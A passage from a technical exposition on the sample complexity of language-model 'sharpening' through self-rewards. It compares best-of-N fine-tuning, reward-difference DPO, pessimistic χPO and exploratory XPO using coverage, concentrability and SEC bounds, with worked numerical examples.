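At δ = 0.1, the numerator is about 3. Sampling therefore stops after 6 draws if the best response so far has a probability of 0.5, and after 300 if its probability is 0.01.

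The learner doesn't know the mode's probability p, but this rule still never stops before log(2/δ)/p draws, because no response has a probability above p and the right-hand side is therefore always at least log(2/δ)/p. After that many draws, the chance of having missed the mode is at most δ/2. The rule stops as soon as the learner has made log(2/δ)/p draws and the mode has appeared, so the expected number of draws is at most (1 + log(2/δ))/p.

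Averaged over prompts, this is (1 + log(2/δ)) · C_cov, with no factor of 1/ε. The number of prompts stays the same, so the total falls to order C_cov · log|Π| · log(1/δ)/(δε). The table gives the draws per prompt for C_cov = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, again with the constants set to one.

| | Same N for every prompt | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per prompt | about 3,000 | about 400 on average |
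| Growth of the total as ε shrinks | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Growth of the lower bound as ε shrinks | 1/ε² | 1/ε |

This is consistent with the earlier lower bound, which applies only to learners that use the same N throughout. For learners that may stop early, Huang and colleagues use the same construction to prove a separate lower bound of order d · C/ε. Such a learner needs only one draw to identify the easy prompt, so the second factor of 1/ε disappears. It still has to search the M responses to each rare prompt, and the first factor remains. In the numerical example, the number of samples drops from nearly nine million to about 1.4 million.

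On model B, early stopping would use about 6 draws on each easy prompt and 30,000 on each hard one, so about 98% of the draws would go to the 1% of prompts that a developer might have been willing to abandon. A cap on the number of draws per prompt would fix that. Early stopping also takes more draws than it needs when several responses tie for the highest probability. If a hundred responses tie at 0.001, one of them will probably turn up within the first 10 or 20 draws, but the rule continues to about 3,000 because it compares k with the probability of a single response.

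The rule also depends on the self-reward being a probability. If a response has probability 0.5, at most one other response can be as likely, so its probability can be used to estimate how long to search for a better one. A score of four out of five from a model judging its own responses doesn't provide this information.

### What the worst case leaves out

The lower bound applies to a class of base models chosen to be as hard as possible, with no structure for a learner to exploit. Finding the favoured response to 999 rare prompts doesn't help the learner find the favoured response to the thousandth. Within one prompt, the learner can't infer anything about unseen responses from those it has seen.

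A language model, by contrast, uses the same weights to respond to every prompt. The term log|Π| already reflects some of the benefit of shared weights. If a single rule determined the favoured response to all 1,000 rare prompts, there would be only M possible base models instead of M^1,000, and the lower bound would fall by a factor of 1,000. The bound would still depend on C_cov, because the learner would still have to sample a favoured response to at least one prompt.

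A learner can need far fewer than C_cov samples when the responses to one prompt share structure. Suppose a response consists of 20 independent yes-or-no choices, and the base model makes the more probable choice 60% of the time at each step. The mode has probability 0.6^20, so C_cov is about 27,000, and best-of-N fine-tuning would need roughly that many draws to find it. But the log-probability of a response is a sum of 20 terms, one per choice. A learner that uses this fact can treat each scored sample as a linear equation and work out the mode from a few dozen samples, even if none of them is the mode.

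## How many pairs does DPO need, and what must they cover?

Best-of-N fine-tuning uses scores only to pick a winner from each batch. Reward-difference DPO trains on the size of the score gap, so it can learn from every pair, including pairs that don't contain the mode. Huang and colleagues nevertheless prove a weaker guarantee for it than for best-of-N fine-tuning. The guarantee also requires more coverage, because the base model has to cover every model that training could return, not just the mode.

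### The guarantee

The learner draws n prompts, samples two responses to each from the base model, and chooses the model in Π with the lowest total squared loss. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Realizability: Π contains the target model π_β.
2. Margin: on every prompt, the mode is at least 1 + γ_margin times as probable under the base model as any other response.
3. Concentrability: for every model π in Π, the average of π(y|x)/π_base(y|x) over responses from π is at most C_conc. Write C_π for this average.
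4. Range: for every model π in Π, the average of (π_base(y|x)/π(y|x))^β over responses from the base model is at most C_loss.

If β is also at most of order γ_margin · δ · ε, the trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened with probability at least 1 − ρ after

m = Õ( C_conc · log³(C_loss · |Π|/ρ) / (γ_margin² · δ² · ε²) )

samples. The notation Õ(·) hides constant factors and some smaller logarithms.

C_π measures how far a model has moved onto responses that the base model rarely produces. It is 1 for the base model and 1/q for a model that always gives one response with base probability q. The target model's probability ratio to the base model is largest at the mode, where it can't exceed 1/p (p is the mode's base probability). Averaged over prompts, the target model's C_π is therefore at most C_cov. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, it is about 1.3, compared with a limit of 2.5.

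C_conc must also bound this quantity for all the other candidates. If Π contains a model that answers every prompt with the same line of gibberish, C_conc is at least one divided by the base probability of that gibberish. A network big enough to memorise arbitrary answers can represent such a model. So for real architectures C_conc is probably extremely large, unless something besides the architecture limits which models training can reach.

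C_loss concerns the opposite problem, where a candidate almost rules out a response the base model often gives. The loss on a pair with that response could be very large, which would make averages over a finite sample unreliable. For the target model, the quantity in the fourth assumption is at most the number of possible responses, and the theorem takes C_loss to be at least that number. The number is huge, but only its logarithm matters. For responses of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm is about 5,800, far less than the 11 billion obtained for log|Π| by counting a network's weight settings.

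### From sampled pairs to the mode

A model π implies the score β log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] for a response y to a prompt x. The proof relates the error in differences between these scores on the sampled pairs to the error on the trained model's own responses.

The trained model has zero error on the sampled pairs. Self-rewards have none of the noise of human labels, so the target model matches every score difference in the sample exactly. Since Π contains the target, the model that training returns must match them too.

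The next step is to bound the error on fresh pairs from the base model. Huang and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, a standard tool for averages of random quantities, but a simpler argument shows the idea. Suppose a candidate has an average squared error of e on fresh pairs, and none of its errors is larger than B. It must then be wrong on at least a fraction e/B² of pairs, so the probability that it matches all n sampled pairs is at most

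(1 − e/B²)^n ≤ exp(−n · e/B²).

Adding this up over all |Π| candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, every candidate that fits the sample has e ≤ B² · log(|Π|/ρ)/n. The errors actually have no fixed limit, but the range assumption makes large ones exponentially rare, so the proof takes B to be of order log(n · C_loss · |Π|/ρ) and bounds the effect of larger errors separately. Multiplying B² by the remaining log|Π| gives the cubed logarithm in the theorem.

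This bound is for responses from the base model, while the quality of the trained model depends on the responses it gives itself. An average over π is the same as an average over the base model in which each response has weight π/π_base. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √(average of (π/π_base)² under π_base) · √e = √(C_π · e).

If π often gives responses that the base model rarely gives, C_π is large, and we can infer little about π from a small error on the sampled pairs.

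The proof then compares the trained model π̂ with an ideal model that always gives the mode. Any model is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implied score, so π̂ does at least as well as the ideal model on that objective. Its average self-reward can still fall short of the ideal for three reasons:

- The implied score is too low for the mode. This costs at most about √(C_cov · e).
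- The implied score is too high for the responses that π̂ prefers. This costs at most about √(C_π̂ · e).
- The KL penalty stops π̂ from moving all the way to the mode. This costs at most β · log C_cov.

The trained model π̂ isn't known in advance, so the proof replaces C_π̂ with C_conc. C_conc appears only for this reason, and C_cov would be enough for the other two terms.

Finally, the margin relates the shortfall in self-reward to how often π̂ misses the mode. Whenever π̂ gives a response other than the mode, it loses at least log(1 + γ_margin) in self-reward. If it misses the mode with probability at least δ on more than a fraction ε of prompts, its average shortfall is at least ε · δ · log(1 + γ_margin), which is roughly ε · δ · γ_margin for a margin below 1. Keeping √(C_conc · e) below that amount requires n to be of order C_conc · B² · log|Π|/(γ_margin² δ² ε²), as the theorem states.

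### What the margin and β cost

Near-ties greatly increase the number of pairs needed because the margin is squared. Suppose the two most probable solutions to a problem differ only in one interchangeable word, and the base model's odds between the two options are 51 to 49. The margin is then about 0.04, and 1/γ_margin² is about 600. Long responses usually contain several such words, so small margins are probably common.

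The theorem assumes a margin on every prompt, but the proof would still work with some exceptions. The shortfall on a near-tied prompt is never negative, so one can leave such prompts out of the last step and count them towards the allowed fraction ε. Huang and colleagues also prove a more general version that allows near-best responses as well as the mode. This adds an error proportional to the slack divided by γ_margin · δ, so the slack must be smaller than about γ_margin · δ · ε for the bound to be useful. They consider some dependence on the margin natural for methods based on reinforcement learning, which control average reward, but they don't know whether the exact form is necessary.

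The condition on β is also stricter than the short version of the theorem states. The full version includes an extra error term, β · log C_conc, so β must be smaller by a further factor of log C_conc. With γ_margin = 1/3, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, C_conc = 100 and constants set to one, the theorem requires a β of about 0.004. But if the mode has a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, the target model already gives it more than half of the probability at β = 0.06. The theorem's β is much smaller because the proof requires the average self-reward to be nearly perfect, which is a stronger condition than giving the mode more than half of the probability.

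A small β also has a drawback, because it amplifies errors in the implied scores. An error of size s in a response's implied score multiplies the model's probability for that response, relative to the others, by e^(s/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 1 multiplies this relative probability by about 22,000.

### A response that no pair contains

An example with three responses shows that the dependence on the whole class is real, not just a weakness of the proof. The base model gives y₁ a probability of 0.6, y₂ almost 0.4 and y₃ one in a million. The mode is y₁ and C_cov is about 1.7, so coverage in the earlier sense is very good. β is 0.1, and Π contains only two models.

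| | Base model | Target model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.6 | 0.989 | 0.0099 |
| y₂ | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| y₃ | 0.000001 | almost 0 | 0.99 |
| C_π | 1 | 1.6 | about 980,000 |

Both trained models make y₁ about 86 times as probable as y₂, the ratio that gives zero loss on any pair made up of y₁ and y₂. There is a 98% chance that y₃ never appears in 10,000 pairs, in which case the data can't distinguish the target from the rival. If training returns the rival, the final model gives the worst response 99% of the time. Seeing y₃ at least once with 95% probability takes about 3 million draws, or 1.5 million pairs, which is the scale C_conc predicts.

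Best-of-N fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. It maximises the likelihood of the kept responses, and that likelihood falls if the model takes probability from them and gives it to the unsampled y₃. Even the first kept y₁ favours the target, because y₁ is a hundred times as probable under the target as under the rival. The DPO loss, by contrast, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two sampled responses, so it doesn't change when a model lowers both by the same factor and gives the difference to y₃.

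The example assumes that training picks the worst of the solutions that fit the pairs perfectly. If a network started from the base model, took small steps and adjusted each response separately, nothing would push it to y₃. But real networks share weights between responses, so changing the probabilities of sampled responses also changes those of unsampled ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), discussed below, describes three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. If the pairs contain only the second and third responses and the second always wins, training increases the weight on the first feature and reduces the weight on the other. The second response becomes less probable, and the first, which no pair contains, becomes the most probable. This helps if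 the first response is the mode, since training has found it without sampling it, but training would also promote gibberish that had the same features.

### The same problem with human preferences

Theorists first met this difficulty in offline preference learning, where the learner has a fixed set of human comparisons. Song, Swamy and colleagues study two coverage conditions for the base model π_base, which generated the responses. Global coverage requires π(y|x)/π_base(y|x) to be at most some constant C_glo for every possible model π and every response y. Since π could give any one response with probability 1, π_base must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo, so C_glo must be at least the number of possible responses. Partial coverage limits the ratio only for models within a certain KL divergence of the base model.

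They prove that DPO needs the global condition. Their construction also has three responses, but the base model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If a DPO model's implied scores for y₁ and y₂ are both slightly too low, by the same amount s, the model gives those two responses a total probability of e^(−s/β) instead of 1, and the rest goes to y₃. At s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, y₃ gets about 10%. At β = 0.01, which is closer to what sharpening needs, it gets 63%. In both cases the KL divergence from the base model is infinite, so the objective that DPO is supposed to maximise is minus infinity.

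This result is worse for DPO than the million-to-one example. Adding the same amount to both responses' implied scores doesn't change the DPO loss, but Song, Swamy and colleagues don't rely on that. They assume the implied scores are accurate in absolute terms, up to a small error, and DPO still fails.

Online RLHF is safer because it measures the KL penalty on responses from the model being trained, so the penalty rises as soon as the model starts to produce y₃. If the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the final KL divergence is at most 2R′/β, and partial coverage is enough for a guarantee. The limit on the reward is essential because RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave y₃ an unlimited score. The paper defends this limit on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

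In practice, the two conditions may differ less than they seem to. At R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A model that always gives one response whose probability under the base model is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, is within that limit. Song, Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large probability ratios.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) is a method based on this analysis. It trains on the existing pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, but at each step it also samples responses from the current model, which need no labels, and adds a KL penalty measured on them. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO. The gain in win rate was smaller with a 1.4-billion-parameter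 model. PPO, the usual algorithm for online RLHF, had a higher win rate than HyPO, but it requires a reward model and an additional value network.

HyPO would resolve the million-to-one example. The target and the rival have the same loss on the sampled pairs, but their KL divergences from the base model are about 0.5 and 13.6, so even a very small KL penalty would favour the target.

### Pessimism

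If the data don't determine a response's score, a learner can assume the score is low. Reinforcement learning theorists call this pessimism. It is attractive because its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the model the learner wants to match, rather than every model in Π.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add pessimism by optimizing the model against an adversarial reward function, which must fit the comparisons but otherwise gives the model as little reward as possible. Under some regularity conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing the DPO loss plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss on responses that the data cover well, such as the preferred ones. Their error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons and depends on how well the data cover the responses of the model one wants to match.

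Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO with a dataset that contains a single comparison, in which response a beats response b. As in the million-to-one example, the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability an unseen response c gets. The fine-tuning loss does determine it, because that loss is lowest when a has all the probability. Best-of-N fine-tuning gets the same protection from its likelihood. Increasing DPO's β doesn't have this effect. According to Liu and colleagues, β only scales the gradient from each pair, whereas the extra loss also changes the gradient's direction.

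Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, dispute that this is enough. They argue that the guarantee needs Π to be convex, meaning roughly that mixtures of candidate models must also be candidates, and that language models don't have this property. Mixing the output probabilities of two networks usually gives a distribution that no single network of the same kind produces.

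Their counterexample has four responses and n preference pairs. The base model gives a₀ a probability of 1/2, a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. Two reward functions are possible, and both give a₀ a reward of 1/2 and a₃ a reward of 0. One gives a₁ a reward of 1 and a₂ a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. With a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, so the two reward functions fit equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one and β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO puts at least about half of the probability on a response with reward 0, even though it could easily have favored a₀, which the data cover well.

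The fine-tuning loss doesn't help in this case. Π contains one model for each reward function, and the two are mirror images that both assign the same probability to each sampled response, so their loss is the same. A mixture of the two would be less extreme, but Π doesn't contain it. A larger β does help DPO in this simple version, but it also keeps the model closer to the base model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that no β works in a more elaborate construction.

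Their own remedy is chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO. It replaces the KL penalty, which uses the average log-ratio, with one based mainly on the average ratio, C_π. In the million-to-one example with β = 0.1, the KL penalty on the rival model is about 1.4, while a penalty of β · C_π is about 98,000. The χPO loss replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_base(y|x), and clips the resulting score differences. The logarithm remains because without it the best model could give some responses zero probability, and the rearrangement behind DPO would fail.

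Under DPO with β = 0.1, raising an implied score by 15 multiplies the ratio z by e^150. Under χPO, the same increase raises z only to about 150, so even if the learner overrated y₃ by that much, y₃ would have a probability of about 0.015%.

The proof has the same structure as the one for reward-difference DPO, with one extra cancellation. The troublesome cost was √(C_π̂ · e), where π̂ is the trained model. The new penalty subtracts β · C_π̂, and for any value of C_π̂

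√(C_π̂ · e) − β · C_π̂ ≤ e/(4β).

The right-hand side doesn't contain C_π̂, so the class-wide bound C_conc isn't needed. It is about √(C · e) + β · C, where C is the coverage coefficient of the model one wants to match. Choosing β near √(e/C) makes this sum of order √(C · e).

### Would pessimism work for self-rewards?

Huang, Block and colleagues expect that pessimism would remove C_conc from their theorem, but they don't prove it. In the argument above, C is exactly C_cov if the model to match always gives the mode. The error e comes from fitting score differences, which the self-reward supplies without noise. Repeating the margin step then suggests that the sample complexity might be of order C_cov · log³(…)/(γ_margin² δ² ε²).

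That argument is only a sketch and could fail in several ways. The χPO theorem assumes win/lose labels that follow Bradley–Terry, and its error bound contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the reward. The factor arises because, when the reward gap is large, the lower-reward response wins so rarely that the labels carry little information about the gap's size. Log-probabilities of long responses easily differ by 20, which makes the factor e^40, or more than 10^17, so the theorem as it stands is useless for self-ranking. Fitting the score differences directly should avoid the factor, but Π would have to contain a different target, flatter than π_β. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the χPO target gives the mode a probability of about 95% instead of 99%.

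There is also reason to think that pessimism suits log-probability rewards unusually well. Rare responses score low on these rewards by definition, whereas with human preferences, a response that never appeared in the data might be excellent, and a pessimistic learner would avoid it without finding out. The early-stopping rule for best-of-N fine-tuning also relies on this property. After enough draws, the best response so far almost certainly scores higher than any unseen response, so pessimism about unseen responses is correct. This doesn't hold for a judge's score or a majority vote, since a rare response can score well on either.

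### Pairs or batches?

The theorem makes DPO look worse than best-of-N fine-tuning on almost every count.

| | Best-of-N fine-tuning | Reward-difference DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | about C_cov/ε | 2 |
| What the base model must cover | the mode (C_cov) | every model in Π (C_conc) |
| Margin | not needed | 1/γ_margin² |
| Dependence on δ | 1/δ | 1/δ² |
| Dependence on ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
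| Dependence on the size of Π | log\|Π\| | log³\|Π\| |

If C_cov = C_conc = 100, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5, γ_margin = 1/3, and all constants and logarithms are set to one, best-of-N fine-tuning draws 1,000 responses to each of 20 prompts, or 20,000 in total. DPO draws two responses to each of 180,000 prompts, or 360,000 in total. Both prompt counts grow with log|Π|, and DPO's grows faster.

The difference in δ matters little, since greedy decoding only needs δ just below 1/2. The rest of the comparison is less certain because it compares two upper bounds. Huang, Block and colleagues say the DPO bound may be "somewhat pessimistic" and would like to see it improved to match best-of-N fine-tuning. The lower bound from the previous section means that no analysis can bring DPO's worst-case requirement below order C_cov · log|Π|/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The theorem's bound is much larger. Its dependence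 on what else Π contains is clearly a real limitation of DPO without some form of pessimism, but the rest of the gap may not be.

DPO trains on two responses per prompt, so if the mode has a probability of 1 in 100, about 98% of pairs don't contain it. DPO can still succeed because it fits a rule for scoring responses and applies that rule to prompts and responses it hasn't seen. Best-of-N fine-tuning samples enough responses to find the mode on most of its training prompts, so it only has to generalise to new prompts. Practical systems often fall between the two, sampling several responses to each prompt and training on a high-scoring one and a low-scoring one. Neither theorem covers this, because such pairs are no longer two random draws and the loss uses win/lose labels.

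None of these versions of DPO scores responses from the model being trained within a round. All the pairs come from the base model, although scoring any other response takes just one pass through that model. In the million-to-one example, a single response from the rival model would almost certainly be y₃, whose self-reward is 13 below that of y₁. One training pair containing y₁ and y₃ would be enough to rule the rival out.

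## How can exploration remove the need for coverage?

Sampling some responses from the model being trained, instead of the base model, does not help much by itself, because training starts at the base model and the first new responses look like the old ones. Exploration also requires pushing the model towards responses that have no score yet.

### Waiting for luck

Theorists first studied this problem for human preferences. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study RLHF in rounds. In each round, the current model responds to a prompt, a person or another model labels a pair of responses, and the learner refits the model on all the pairs so far. The usual version, online DPO, takes both responses from the current model and uses the ordinary DPO loss. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because new kinds of response appear only by chance.

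Online DPO can provably fail even when a prompt has just two possible responses. Suppose the base model gives the better response a tiny probability. Until that response turns up, every pair consists of two copies of the worse one and contains no information. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model for which online DPO, with a probability that doesn't shrink with β, stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the KL-penalised objective for the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. A smaller β lengthens the delay because it lets the optimal model concentrate on a response that the base model produces more rarely.

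This example doesn't carry over directly to log-probability self-rewards. Under those rewards the best response is the most probable one, so with two possible responses it has a probability of at least one half. The most probable response can be rare only if there are a great many others, each rarer still. There are enough possible responses for this when responses are long.

### The optimism bonus

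Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two ways. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from the base model. The loss also gets an extra term,

α · (sum of log π(y′|x) over all the base-model responses y′ collected so far),

where α is a positive weight. Training minimises the total, so the extra term favours models that take probability away from the base model's usual responses and give it to others. The DPO part of the loss limits this, since it rises when the probability goes to responses that have already lost comparisons.

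The term implements a principle from reinforcement learning called optimism. The learner acts on the explanation that predicts the highest reward among those that fit the data. Either the learner gets that reward, or it collects data that contradict the prediction. Optimism is usually hard to compute, because the learner has to work out the best achievable result under every candidate reward function. With DPO this is easy, because every model π is already the best model for its own implied score, β log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)].

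A little algebra shows the connection. Measure a model by its average implied score minus the KL penalty. For π itself the two parts are equal, so the result is zero. The base model pays no penalty, and its average implied score is the average of β log[π(y′|x)/π_base(y′|x)] over its own responses, which is negative or zero. The improvement over the base model that π promises is therefore

β · (average of log π_base(y′|x) − average of log π(y′|x)), both over base-model responses.

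Only the last average depends on π. Minimizing it means choosing the model with the largest predicted improvement, and estimating it requires responses from the base model.

Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to online DPO. In a small experiment, XPO matched DPO variants with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data, though they call the evaluation preliminary.

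### Coverability

The guarantee for XPO does not depend on how well the base model covers anything. It depends on the coverability of the model class Π. This is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ satisfies

π(y|x) ≤ C · μ(y|x)

for every model π in Π, every prompt x and every response y. Concentrability (C_conc) measures how well the base model covers the candidates, whereas coverability measures how well the most suitable distribution would cover them. The learner doesn't have to know that distribution or sample from it.

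For a single prompt, coverability is the sum over responses of the highest probability that any model in Π gives each one. In the million-to-one example from the previous section, the highest probabilities under the two candidate models are 0.989 for y₁, 0.011 for y₂ and 0.99 for y₃. Coverability is therefore about 2, while C_conc is about 980,000. Coverability can't exceed the number of models or the number of responses.

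To get within ε of the best value of the KL-penalised objective, XPO needs a number of pairs of order

coverability · log|Π| / ε².

Here ε is a shortfall in the objective, not a share of prompts. The full bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, which, as with χPO, would make the guarantee useless when the reward is the log-probability of a long response.

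### The version for self-rewards

Huang and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by fitting the score differences themselves, which a self-ranking learner can compute exactly. One round of their version goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Sample a response y from the current model and a response y′ from the base model. In the first round these are the same model.
3. Compute the log-probability of both responses under the base model and add the scored pair to all the earlier ones.
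4. Refit, choosing the model π in Π that minimises

w · (sum of log π(y′|x)) + (sum of err_π(x, y, y′)²).

Both sums cover all the pairs so far, and w is the weight of the bonus. The error err_π is the model's implied score for y minus its implied score for y′, minus the actual difference in self-reward. Reward-difference DPO squares this same error.

After T rounds, the learner estimates the KL-penalised objective for each round's model on fresh prompts and keeps the best one.

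The plus sign between the two sums corrects the algorithm listing in both the preprint and the conference paper by Huang and colleagues, which print a minus sign there. With a minus sign, the learner would look for the model that fits the scores as badly as possible. Their proof has a plus sign and wouldn't work without it. The minus sign is correct in the original XPO, where it precedes the logarithm of a probability, and was probably left in by mistake when the loss was changed to a squared loss. The proof also gives the bonus more weight relative to the loss than the listing does. The formula above follows the proof, where w shrinks as one over the square root of the planned number of rounds.

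In the million-to-one example, the first pair almost certainly contains only y₁ and y₂, so the target and the rival fit it equally well. The bonus then favours the rival because it gives each of these responses about a hundredth of the probability that the target does, so the learner picks the worse model first. In the second round, the rival produces y₃ with 99% probability. It implies a score for y₃ that is 1.8 above the score for y₁, but the actual self-reward for y₃ is 13.3 below that for y₁. The squared error on this pair is about 228, so the learner switches to the target unless w is above about 20. Passive DPO needed about 1.5 million pairs to get this far.

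The bonus keeps growing by about 4.6 · w per round. At w = 1, it would outweigh the squared error again after about 50 pairs, and the learner would try the rival once more. Returning to the rival does little harm, because the last step keeps the best model from any round.

Pessimism would also have rejected the rival, but it would steer the learner away from an unscored mode as well.

### Running out of ways to be wrong

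An optimistic learner could in principle go from one bad model to the next for a very long time. The proof limits how often this can happen. It starts from an exact identity for the current model π_t, whose shortfall is the gap between its value on the KL-penalised objective and the best possible value:

shortfall = β · (average of log π_t(y′|x) − log π_β(y′|x) over base-model responses) + (average of err_{π_t} over pairs with y from π_t and y′ from the base model).

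The bonus keeps the part with the factor β at or below about zero, apart from sampling error. The target π_β is in Π and has zero squared loss on every pair, so refitting selects π_t over π_β only if π_t gives the collected base-model responses a lower probability than π_β does. A model with a large shortfall must therefore overrate its own responses relative to the base model's.

But the same model has just fitted all the earlier pairs fairly well. The sequential extrapolation coefficient, or SEC, measures how often a model can fit the old pairs and still be wrong on the new ones. Write E_i for an average over pairs with y from π_i and y′ from the base model. Then SEC(Π) is the largest possible value, over all sequences of models π_1, …, π_T in Π, of

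sum over t of (E_t[err_{π_t}])² / max(λ, sum over i < t of E_i[err_{π_t}²]).

The numerator is the squared average error of model t on its own responses. The denominator adds up the same model's squared errors on responses from all earlier models. The constant λ, which the theorem sets to the square of the largest possible self-reward, stops very small denominators from inflating the sum.

A term is large only if the model makes a mistake that the earlier pairs hardly tested. The new pairs then test that mistake, so any later model that makes it has a larger denominator. If there is only one way to be wrong and every model is wrong in that way to the same degree, term t is 1/(t − 1), and the terms sum to about log T over T rounds. With d independent ways to be wrong, the sum is about d · log T. If the learner can be wrong about each of a million responses separately, SEC can be about a million.

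If SEC is 200, for example, at most 400 rounds can have a term above one half. In the other rounds, the error on new responses is small compared with the accumulated error on old ones, which the refit keeps down. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an average shortfall of order

(R_max + V_max) · √(SEC · log(|Π|T/ρ)/T),

where R_max and V_max are limits on the size of the self-reward and of the implied scores, and ρ is the allowed probability of failure. At least one round does as well as the average.

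According to Huang and colleagues, coverability always bounds SEC from above, but in the worst case SEC can be as large as C_conc. The guarantee therefore doesn't contradict the worst-case lower bound. The base models in that lower bound have no structure, so the learner can be wrong about each response separately, and SEC is as large as the number of responses the learner would otherwise have to sample.

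### What the theorem guarantees

The short version of Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes a margin γ_margin, a limit R_max on the log-probabilities, and a class Π that contains the target for β = γ_margin / (2 log(2|Y|/δ)), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. XPO then produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model with probability at least 1 − ρ after

m = Õ( SEC · log(|Π|/ρ) / (γ_margin² · δ² · ε²) )

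samples. Compared with the theorem for reward-difference DPO, SEC takes the place of C_conc. The base model's coverage doesn't appear.

The formal version in their appendix is less tidy:

m = Õ( R_max² · SEC · log(𝒩/ρ) · log²(|Y|/δ) / (γ_margin² · δ² · ε²) ).

𝒩 is the number of models needed to closely approximate every model in Π. It replaces |Π| so that the theorem also applies to infinite classes. The other two new factors, R_max² and log²(|Y|/δ), greatly affect the size of the bound.

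The squared logarithm comes from β. With the theorem's β, the target gives each response other than the mode a probability of at most δ/(2|Y|), so together they get at most δ/2. The trained model then has to be close to the target. Its shortfall on the objective is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β), and the proof requires this to be below β · ε · δ/12. A smaller β therefore means the objective must be optimized more precisely, and the number of pairs grows as 1/β².

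R_max must be at least 1 + log(1/π_base(y|x)) for every response y, including the rarest, whose probability is at most 1/|Y|. So the two factors together are at least of order (log|Y|)⁴. For the 500-token responses considered earlier, log|Y| is about 5,800 and its fourth power is about 10^15. At γ_margin = 1/3 and δ = 1/2, the prescribed β is about 0.00003.

Whether exploration gives the better guarantee depends on how poor the coverage is. If every token of a 500-token mode has a conditional probability of 0.9, the expected wait for the mode is nearly 10^23 draws, and the exploration bound could be lower despite its fixed factor of 10^15 if SEC and log 𝒩 were small enough. If C_cov is 100, the guarantee for best-of-N fine-tuning is far better. Exploration's advantage is that the extra factors in its bound grow as the fourth power of the response length, while the waiting time can grow exponentially.

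The bound still depends somewhat on coverage. R_max is at least log(1/p), where p is the mode's probability on any given prompt, so a rarer mode raises the bound, but only logarithmically. For a waiting time of 10^23, the logarithm is about 53.

Huang and colleagues expect that a more careful proof could replace R_max with log C_loss. This would help when some responses are far rarer than 1/|Y|. It wouldn't remove the fourth power, because they also take C_loss to be at least |Y|.

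### A class with few ways to be wrong

For the theorem to be useful, SEC has to be much smaller than the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues show that this happens for linear softmax models, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) = exp(⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩) / (sum of the same expression over all responses).

The feature vector φ(x, y) describes a response with d numbers and is fixed in advance. The parameter vector θ gives each of the d features a weight, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Feature vectors have norm at most 1, and θ has norm at most B.

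If the base model has parameters θ\*, raising its probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β multiplies θ\* by the same number. The target's parameters are therefore θ_β = (1 + 1/β) · θ\*, and the target is in the class if B is large enough. The error on a pair also has a simple form:

err_{π_θ}(x, y, y′) = β · ⟨φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), θ − θ_β⟩.

A wrong θ can differ from θ_β in at most d independent directions. Once the pairs have tested a direction, models that are wrong in that direction fit the pairs badly. Huang and colleagues prove that SEC is at most of order d · log(T + 1). The number of samples needed is then polynomial in d, B, log|Y|, 1/γ_margin, 1/δ and 1/ε, and does not depend on C_cov.

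C_cov can be exponential in d. In the paper's example, there is one prompt, and the set of responses Y consists of exponentially many unit vectors in d dimensions, at least 1/4 apart from each other. Each response is its own feature vector, and θ\* is one of the responses, y\*. The mode is y\*, because no other unit vector has as large an inner product with θ\*. The separation guarantees a margin of about 3%. But y\* is at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as any other response, so its probability is at most 7.4/|Y|. Best-of-N fine-tuning therefore needs exponentially many draws here, since the best of fewer draws is usually some other response.

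Coverability is also exponential, because when B is large, every response has a model in the class that concentrates on it. A guarantee in terms of coverability would be useless in this example, whereas SEC stays near d.

Huang and colleagues call the result "quite stylized". Anyone who knew θ\* could simply multiply it by 1 + 1/β, but the learner in the theorem doesn't know θ\* and has to work from sampled responses and their scores.

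### Does the gain come from exploration?

The example compares XPO with best-of-N fine-tuning. Besides exploring, XPO uses the size of the score differences, while best-of-N fine-tuning uses only which response won. To find out which difference matters, one can remove the exploration and keep the scores, which leaves passive reward-difference DPO. Huang and colleagues don't make this comparison. The derivation below uses their definitions but isn't in their paper.

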